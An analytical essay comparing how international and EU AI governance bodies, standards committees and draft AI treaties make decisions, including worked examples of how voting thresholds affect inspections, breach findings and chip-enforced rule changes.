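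The panel's first publication, a preliminary report of July 2026, only partly explains how the panel makes decisions. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"; "unilateral" is presumably an error for "unanimous". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that it had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

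This is looser than consensus in a treaty body, but how much looser is unclear. Broad consensus among 40 people could mean that 27 agree, or 38. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, ask the panel to publish the threshold it uses, explain how it handles minority positions and describe competing views where members disagree. They point out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Dignum has some stake in the matter because she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

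Their criticism matters most for findings that the report leaves out. Suppose 24 of the 40 members consider a risk serious and 16 consider it exaggerated. If the panel reports the split, a government learns that most of the experts are worried. If the panel publishes only what nearly everyone accepts, the report omits the risk, and the government may conclude that nobody is worried. This practice also excludes disputed reassurances, so it does not always make a report less alarming.

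In this case it evidently did not remove every alarming finding. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The members also had little time to write up their disagreements. They first met in March 2026 and finished within about three months, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. In that time they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

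According to the United Nations, the findings of its scientific panel on AI are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have given governments a say through a council that approved the annual report by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if that failed, and added dissenting opinions in footnotes. The council could also have changed the wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. In the negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide its work. Richer countries opposed any channel for political influence and largely got their way.

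The AI panel gained speed and independence, but none of the 117 governments that voted for its members has formally accepted anything it has written. In contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and has become harder as climate policy has become more political, but once governments have approved the summary, they cannot easily disown it.

### American experts without American support

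Two Americans, the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the 40-member panel despite their government's objection. Like the other members, they serve in a personal capacity. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The American government is not among the listed donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. It is not publicly known to have dropped its objection or offered the panel any help.

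This has probably done little damage so far, because the panel only synthesises existing research and has no right to inspect models. It depends more on what companies publish than on how many governments support it. American and Chinese firms develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but then draws heavily on such evidence itself.

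American opposition may matter more in 2027, when the General Assembly can decide whether the panel should continue on its present terms. The United States will have one of 193 votes and no veto, but it can have more influence through funding, because it is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget and the panel's support staff must be paid from existing resources. The panel also plans briefs on particular topics. Its next annual report is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

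### A report whose chair has the last word

The International AI Safety Report covers some of the same topics but has a clearer rule. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Its advisory panel consists of nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

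The UK government wrote the procedure for the early editions. Under its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair and support staff first seek consensus among the advisers. If that fails, "the Chair will make a final decision" on the substance. The advisers do not vote, and no country has a veto. The advisers then see a near-final version, and the report can note dissenting views, according to the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel*.

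An objection by a powerful government has already tested the arrangement. The United States supported the first full edition, published in January 2025. It reportedly commented on a draft of the second but declined to back the final text. Bengio published it anyway in February 2026, with the support of about 30 countries and international organisations. Under a strict consensus rule, the United States could have blocked publication.

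The drawback is that much depends on one person's judgement. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI companies. He may be an excellent choice for all three, but any agreement among the three texts is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They criticise the panel for not explaining how it ranked its topics, but they do not question those members' integrity.

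The government institutes that test AI models have even fewer procedural rules. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has no published voting rule and hardly needs one, because the institutes only run joint tests and compare methods, and any institute that disagrees can stay out of an exercise or publish its own results. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had done earlier that year.

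The United States has stayed in this network while opposing the UN panel. One reason may be that the network does not take votes, so other members cannot outvote the United States. But the network is also small, technical and made up mostly of American allies, and any of these could explain the preference equally well.

### The EU's board and its scientific panel

Most of these bodies only publish findings, and the EU is the main exception. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

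Two bodies advise the Commission on this. The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. Under Article 65 of the Act, the representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes, and those rules set out how the Board votes on other matters. The Board's opinions do not bind the Commission, so when a government loses a vote there, the result affects only the advice the Commission receives.

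Governments have more power in a separate committee, which votes on the Commission's detailed rules for applying the Act. A qualified majority of states can approve or reject a draft. If neither side has one, the Commission may usually adopt the draft unless a simple majority, 14 states, opposes it. This works partly as a red-light rule, since abstentions make it harder to stop the Commission.

The EU's other advisory body is a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission. The Commission set the panel's procedures in a March 2025 regulation, as the Act required, whereas the UN panel had to devise its own. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk, a classification that carries extra duties.

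An alert has to give reasons and identify the company concerned, but it does not establish that the company broke the rules. After informing the Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate but does not have to. A mistaken alert therefore means some time and paperwork for a company, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model on the market. This supports letting the experts raise an alert on a fairly low threshold and requiring a higher one before the Commission restricts a model. National governments do not vote at either stage, so a company cannot avoid an investigation by persuading a blocking minority of them.

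### How a standard passes

Companies have more influence over technical standards, which specify how to test an AI system or manage its risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write global AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Companies have no vote of their own, but their employees sit on national committees and do much of the drafting.

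ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. Somebody therefore has to judge which opponents are important. Drafts then go to ballot, where they pass if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of less active members, are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

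The second test can be harder to pass. Suppose 30 active members vote 21 to 9 for a draft, or 70% in favour. Ten other countries also vote, seven for and three against. The opponents have 12 of the 40 votes, or 30%, so the draft fails.

Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, went through the same ISO and IEC joint committee that now oversees AI standards, and the dispute over it was more bitter than any over an AI standard so far. In September 2007 the draft failed both approval tests, with 53% support among active members and 26% of all votes against. After revisions it passed in 2008, with 75% support and 14% against.

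Before the 2007 ballot, a number of companies that did business with Microsoft joined the Swedish national committee and voted yes. A Microsoft employee had offered some of them marketing help in return, an offer the company later called a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled the result, officially because one firm had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. After the 2008 ballot, Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed on procedural grounds and lost. The threshold stayed the same throughout, but it could not protect the vote because one interested company was able to enlarge the electorate. Whaling countries had made a similar complaint about new members in 1982.

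A country that loses an ISO vote need not adopt the standard, but European countries must adopt a European standard even if they voted against it. A draft European standard needs the support of at least 55% of the national standards bodies voting, representing at least 65% of the population of the countries that vote. Once it passes, every national body must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. A company that follows a standard the Commission has recognised under the AI Act is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, so the vote can shift the burden of proof for every firm that sells AI in Europe.

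The AI standards are badly late. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed drafts that passed the first ballot to be published without the usual final vote, and assigned small groups to finish several texts. Some experts who had worked on the drafts objected that this bypassed consensus. The change kept the voting threshold the same but removed one of the two votes at which objectors could block a draft.

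### Signatures instead of votes

Each company decides for itself whether to adopt a voluntary code. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act on transparency, copyright and safety. Nearly 1,000 participants commented on drafts, but a small group of independent experts wrote the text, and nobody voted on it. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology executives signed it. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

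| Company | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not among the first signatories | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed | Not among the six |

Meta refused to sign the code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, because it applies to companies that sell in the EU whether or not they sign the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. By contrast, a whaling country that objects to a rule is exempt from it.

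Meta may have signed the accord because its terms are less demanding and carry no penalties, but a company also has reasons to please its own country's president that do not apply to Brussels. A missing signature does not show that a company refused to sign. Amazon and Microsoft are not publicly known to have refused the accord, and may not have been invited.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code, so comparing signatories with other companies is a poor test of its effect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so by signing they promised much of what they already did. If they behave better than companies that didn't sign, the code may explain little of the difference. Meta had also published a framework, so its refusal to sign doesn't prove that it had no safety policy. A better test would be whether signatories follow the parts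 of the code that were new to them, even when this delays a product.

A binding order from one government works much faster. Tucker and colleagues describe how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used its export-control powers to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The government reversed the suspension after 18 days. No international body had voted on the order, and users in other countries lost access without their governments having any say.

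## Voting rules for a future AI inspection body

The order that disabled Anthropic's models came from a single government. An international body with similar powers exists only in draft proposals, most of which are more specific about computing power than about voting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Governments would review this limit at least once a year, and a future agency would adjust it, but the articles on revising the limit do not specify how many governments would have to agree. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that the EU lets its AI Office revise the similar threshold in the AI Act.

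Two drafts contain exact voting rules, but the rules contradict each other, although both drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, would probably be catastrophic if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15. The rules in the last column come from *Article III* and *Article IV* of the book's draft.

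| Decision | Scher and colleagues (two members) | The book's draft (15 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Consensus | More than half |
| Declaring a breach | Consensus | More than half, under the general rule |
| Appointing the Director-General | Consensus | Two-thirds |
| Exempting a training run from the limit | Staff decide, but either member can veto | Two-thirds |
| Changing a limit urgently | Director-General decides for 30 days, then consensus | Director-General decides for 30 days, then more than half |

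### A council of two

In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, specialists in a Coalition Technical Body track AI chips, review training runs and set technical limits. Under the agreement's red-light rule, their decisions stand unless at least one Council member vetoes them. The WTO's rule for panel reports is at the opposite extreme, because every member must agree to reject a report.

The rule lets the staff act before the Council meets. A Director-General who learns that a new method makes small training runs dangerous can lower the limit the same day. The lower limit lasts 30 days, then needs both governments' approval to continue. At that point the rule becomes a green-light rule, and either government can end the new limit by withholding approval.

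The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a company with permission for a training run cannot know when that permission can no longer be vetoed. The OPCW's Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. A deadline of a few days would remove most of the uncertainty without taking away anyone's veto.

A threshold of one also becomes a serious obstacle as membership grows. Suppose each member would independently let 95% of staff decisions stand. Then 90% of decisions would stand with two members, 77% with five, and fewer than half with 15. Scher and colleagues want other powerful states to be able to join the Council, but they say the agreement is most flexible if few parties have to approve changes.

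The draft has a green-light rule for inspections, under which a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council. It does not bar the suspected government from taking part in the decision, so China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one on its own territory or in Britain. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has a red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote. The draft's Council also decides whether a state has broken the agreement, so neither founding member can be found in breach without its own consent.

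Other parts of the draft partly make up for this. The staff must share all the information they receive with the United States and China, and both governments keep their own intelligence operations. Every training run of more than 10²² operations also needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. China could veto an inspection of a suspected secret data centre, but it could not hide from the United States what the staff already knew, or get approval for a declared run that the American inspector opposed.

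The remaining members would have no vote or veto. If the United States and China agreed, India would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. India could reject individual inspectors but not the inspection. The two governments could also amend the agreement for all members. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Many governments already resent having no seat on the IAEA Board, and under this agreement they could not even be elected to a seat.

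MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the Council acts by "unanimous consensus", a phrase that combines two different rules. If China abstained on an inspection in a third country, its abstention would stop the inspection under unanimity but not under consensus.

### A council of fifteen

The book's draft gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats but no veto. The other ten members would be elected by region. On substantive matters, the proposed council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then vote.

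The draft requires "a majority" to order an inspection but does not specify whether that means a majority of all members or only of those voting. If it means all 15 members, an inspection needs eight votes. If it means those voting, six votes could be enough, because the quorum is ten.

The ten elected members could run this council by themselves, because they would make up a quorum and have exactly the two-thirds needed to appoint or dismiss the Director-General, even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all voted against them. Those five seem very unlikely to accept that. According to its introduction, the draft is only an illustration, written by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

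The draft requires a simple majority for an inspection and two-thirds for an exemption from the training limit. This difference would be worth keeping under almost any arrangement. If missing a danger is worse than delaying a useful project, it makes sense for governments to need more votes to relax a limit than to approve an inspection.

### Votes built into chips

In both drafts, an outvoted government can still refuse to obey. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a way to make refusal much harder. Each AI chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the authorised parties had signed them digitally. To disobey, an outvoted government would have to defeat the processor or find chips without one.

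In the basic version, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign every change, so each has a veto. The approver most willing to take risks therefore decides how strict the rules can be, because it can block any restriction.

The alternative is "k of n" voting, under which a change needs at least k of n votes, which may be weighted. Aarne and Petrie write that a state can block changes alone if it has at least n − k votes, but it needs n − k + 1. If there are 100 votes and a change needs 67, a state with 33 votes cannot block it, because the others hold the remaining 67. A state that accepted 33 votes instead of 34, believing that gave it a veto, could be outvoted on changes it expected to block.

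Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, they argue, other governments could pass rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, or try to force the leading country to share its technology. They also see a case for a k-of-n rule, which would let a large majority restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Governments might accept this if they did not know which of them that state would be. But the United States and China have a fairly good idea that it would be one of them, so the argument is more likely to appeal to other governments.

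Weighted voting can give a member a veto without naming that member in the rules. Forethought notes that the IMF needs 85% of votes to amend its founding agreement, and the United States is the only member with more than 15%. At Intelsat, an early satellite organisation, important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without them. An AI body could use a similar rule to let allies delay a leading state without blocking it permanently.

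Chips that enforce votes also create a new problem, because every chip would lock if the approvers failed to agree on new rules before the old ones expired. The rules have to expire so that owners cannot keep using an outdated version, and Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about three months. To prevent a lockout, some of the approvers could extend the old rules.

Suppose there are three approvers. If extending the rules takes only one signature, an approver can publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If it takes two, any two approvers can threaten to let the rules expire unless the third meets their demands.

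A later version of the device might fall back on a basic set of rules instead of locking. These rules would allow most ordinary uses but not research on the most advanced models. An outvoted state could then in effect opt out of the new rules and keep most of its chips running. This would make k of n easier to accept, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would agree to stay out of advanced research indefinitely.

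All of this depends on being able to measure computation on the chip and prove that a training run followed the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current technology cannot yet do either reliably enough for a treaty. Until it can, inspectors will need governments to let them in.

### Four decisions under three rules

The right voting threshold depends on what the body is deciding. Suppose an inspection body has a council of 15 and sets its thresholds as shares of its full membership, so a simple majority is eight votes and two-thirds is ten. The staff have tested a company's new AI model and found that it can plan attacks on power grids. The company's home state and two of its allies sit on the council and oppose every measure against the company. The other 12 members judge each case on the evidence.

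The council's first decision is whether to publish the test result. Under a simple majority, the home state needs five of the 12 undecided members to block publication, and the result could be out within days. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs only three, and the sponsors may spend weeks bargaining for the last votes. Under consensus, it can block publication alone. If governments then see no report on a model, they cannot tell whether the model passed its tests or its home state suppressed the result.

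The company could lose customers if a false alarm is published, but the staff can repeat the test and correct the report. A government that votes against publication and loses cannot undo the disclosure. If testing is voluntary, the company can retaliate by refusing to submit its next model. These risks hardly justify a vote. The staff could give the company a few days to respond and then publish, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under the more cautious draft by Scher and colleagues, details stay secret unless the Director-General thinks that releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

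The second decision is whether to inspect the company's data centre. The only grounds are the staff's suspicion that the company is training a more dangerous model there. Suppose each undecided member, independently of the others, votes for an inspection 80% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it is not. The table also includes a red-light rule like the OPCW's, under which an inspection goes ahead unless at least 12 members vote to stop it, and the home state cannot vote.

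| Rule | Real dangers inspected, if the home state has no seat or allies | Real dangers inspected, if it has a seat and two allies | False alarms inspected, if it has a seat and two allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light rule | Nearly all | Nearly all | 75% |
| Simple majority | 99.6% | 93% | 1% |
| Two-thirds | 94% | 56% | 0.02% |
| Consensus | 4% | None | None |

Three loyal votes have little effect under a simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule they let 44% of real dangers go uninspected. The red-light rule misses almost no real dangers but leads to many unnecessary inspections. Whether those are acceptable depends on how much each inspection costs and how well inspectors protect commercial secrets. These percentages no longer hold if half of the undecided members follow one large power.

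Speed matters most for this decision, because a company can copy or delete a model in much less than a day. If the council has to spend 24 hours seeking consensus, the home state's delegate will attend the discussions and can warn the company. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it only after the Council orders the inspection.

If the home state loses the vote, it may refuse to admit the inspectors, as Iran has done at its bombed sites. Two more votes for the inspection would probably not change its decision. The company has less choice, because its government can compel it to admit the inspectors.

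If the inspectors get in, the council's third decision is whether to declare a breach. The evidence should be better by now. Suppose each undecided member recognises a real breach 90% of the time. A simple majority then declares 99.6% of real breaches and a two-thirds majority 89%. The two votes have to be considered together, because the council cannot declare a breach that nobody inspected:

| Votes needed to inspect | Votes needed to declare a breach | Real breaches that end in a finding |
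|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 92% |
| 8 | 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

The body can therefore accept a two-thirds rule for the finding if inspections need only a simple majority. The case for it is also stronger here, because a false finding could lead to sanctions and the main danger to the inspected state is a hostile bloc. Eight rivals could condemn the state under a simple majority, but they would have to persuade two outsiders under a two-thirds rule. The higher threshold offers less protection against a faulty test, which could mislead ten governments as easily as eight.

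Speed matters less at this point if the staff can suspend the training run while the council debates. Under consensus, the home state can block the finding indefinitely. Under the other rules, it will probably call the finding political and reject it. But sanctions work only if other governments apply them, so a finding backed by ten governments is worth more than one backed by eight, even if the home state ignores both.

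The fourth decision is whether to tighten the test standard for all companies, including by lowering the amount of computation above which a model must be tested. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If the council leaves its limit unchanged for two years, developers can train models below it that would previously have needed nine times as much computation. If the council takes seven years to agree, as the parties to the ozone treaty did over HFCs, that figure rises to more than 2,000 times. Their draft also bans the research behind this trend, and the ban would slow the trend if it worked. Without such a ban, if a consensus rule kept the standard unchanged, more dangers would escape testing every year.

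A simple majority can update standards quickly enough to keep up with changes in AI, but if a standard passes with the minimum eight votes, a later council can repeal it after one government changes its mind. Companies may then put off buying test equipment, as shipowners put off ordering cleaner ships. A two-thirds majority takes longer to assemble, but the standards it adopts are less likely to be repealed. If a standard is too strict, safe models will fail the test, but the burden will fall on all competitors until the body revises it. Outvoted governments have less reason to defy a general standard than a finding against one of their own companies, because they may want the standard to bind their rivals, and companies will need to meet it in any large market that enforces it.

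The council could also lower the limit each year on a fixed schedule unless two-thirds of its members voted to keep it. Deadlock would then make the standard stricter, and governments that wanted more computation would have to secure the two-thirds majority.

### Whether the leading states should have a veto

The main argument for a veto is that a treaty without the United States or China would leave out much of the work it was meant to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Each country therefore needs the other to join, and either can refuse. A veto may also make the body safer to belong to. Without one, a nuclear power that believed its rivals could vote to shut down its data centres might leave the treaty or hide its chips.

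The historical record only partly supports this argument. Forethought says the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, because the body did not offer weighted voting. But the United States still has not joined, even though a 1994 revision guaranteed it a council seat and let groups of states with large interests block decisions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more important exception, because all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined it although none of them can veto an inspection. In the nuclear test ban talks, China held out for a higher voting threshold for inspections, not for a veto. Great powers may be less willing to accept AI inspections that they cannot block alone, because chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by the 1990s, whereas governments expect AI to bring them wealth and power.

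The case against a veto is that it protects the states that most need inspection. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions over nuclear violations, and argues that AI institutions should prevent this. If the American and Chinese governments could veto inspections, inspectors could enter a university laboratory in Brazil more easily than the American and Chinese data centres where a dangerous model would be most likely to appear.

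A veto can also make a dispute more violent. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions" without a prior vote. These can include cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a Council member that ordered a strike could block any criticism of it. If China vetoed an inspection that the United States considered urgent, the United States would lose a peaceful way to check its suspicions but could still attack.

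Aarne and Petrie mention a view more favourable to vetoes, that AI development should go ahead only if all the major powers consent. A veto of this kind favours caution because it can stop something from being built, whereas a veto over an inspection or a restriction favours the developer. The leading states could therefore have a veto over exemptions, amendments and perhaps the budget, but not over inspections or the publication of results. A suspected state would have no vote in its own case, as under the chemical weapons rule.

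A council of two could not adopt this compromise. If the United States were under suspicion and lost its vote, China alone would decide whether to inspect it, and neither government would sign such a treaty. The rule works only if the council has enough other members to outvote the accuser, so the United States and China would have to share control of the body with governments that have far less advanced AI.
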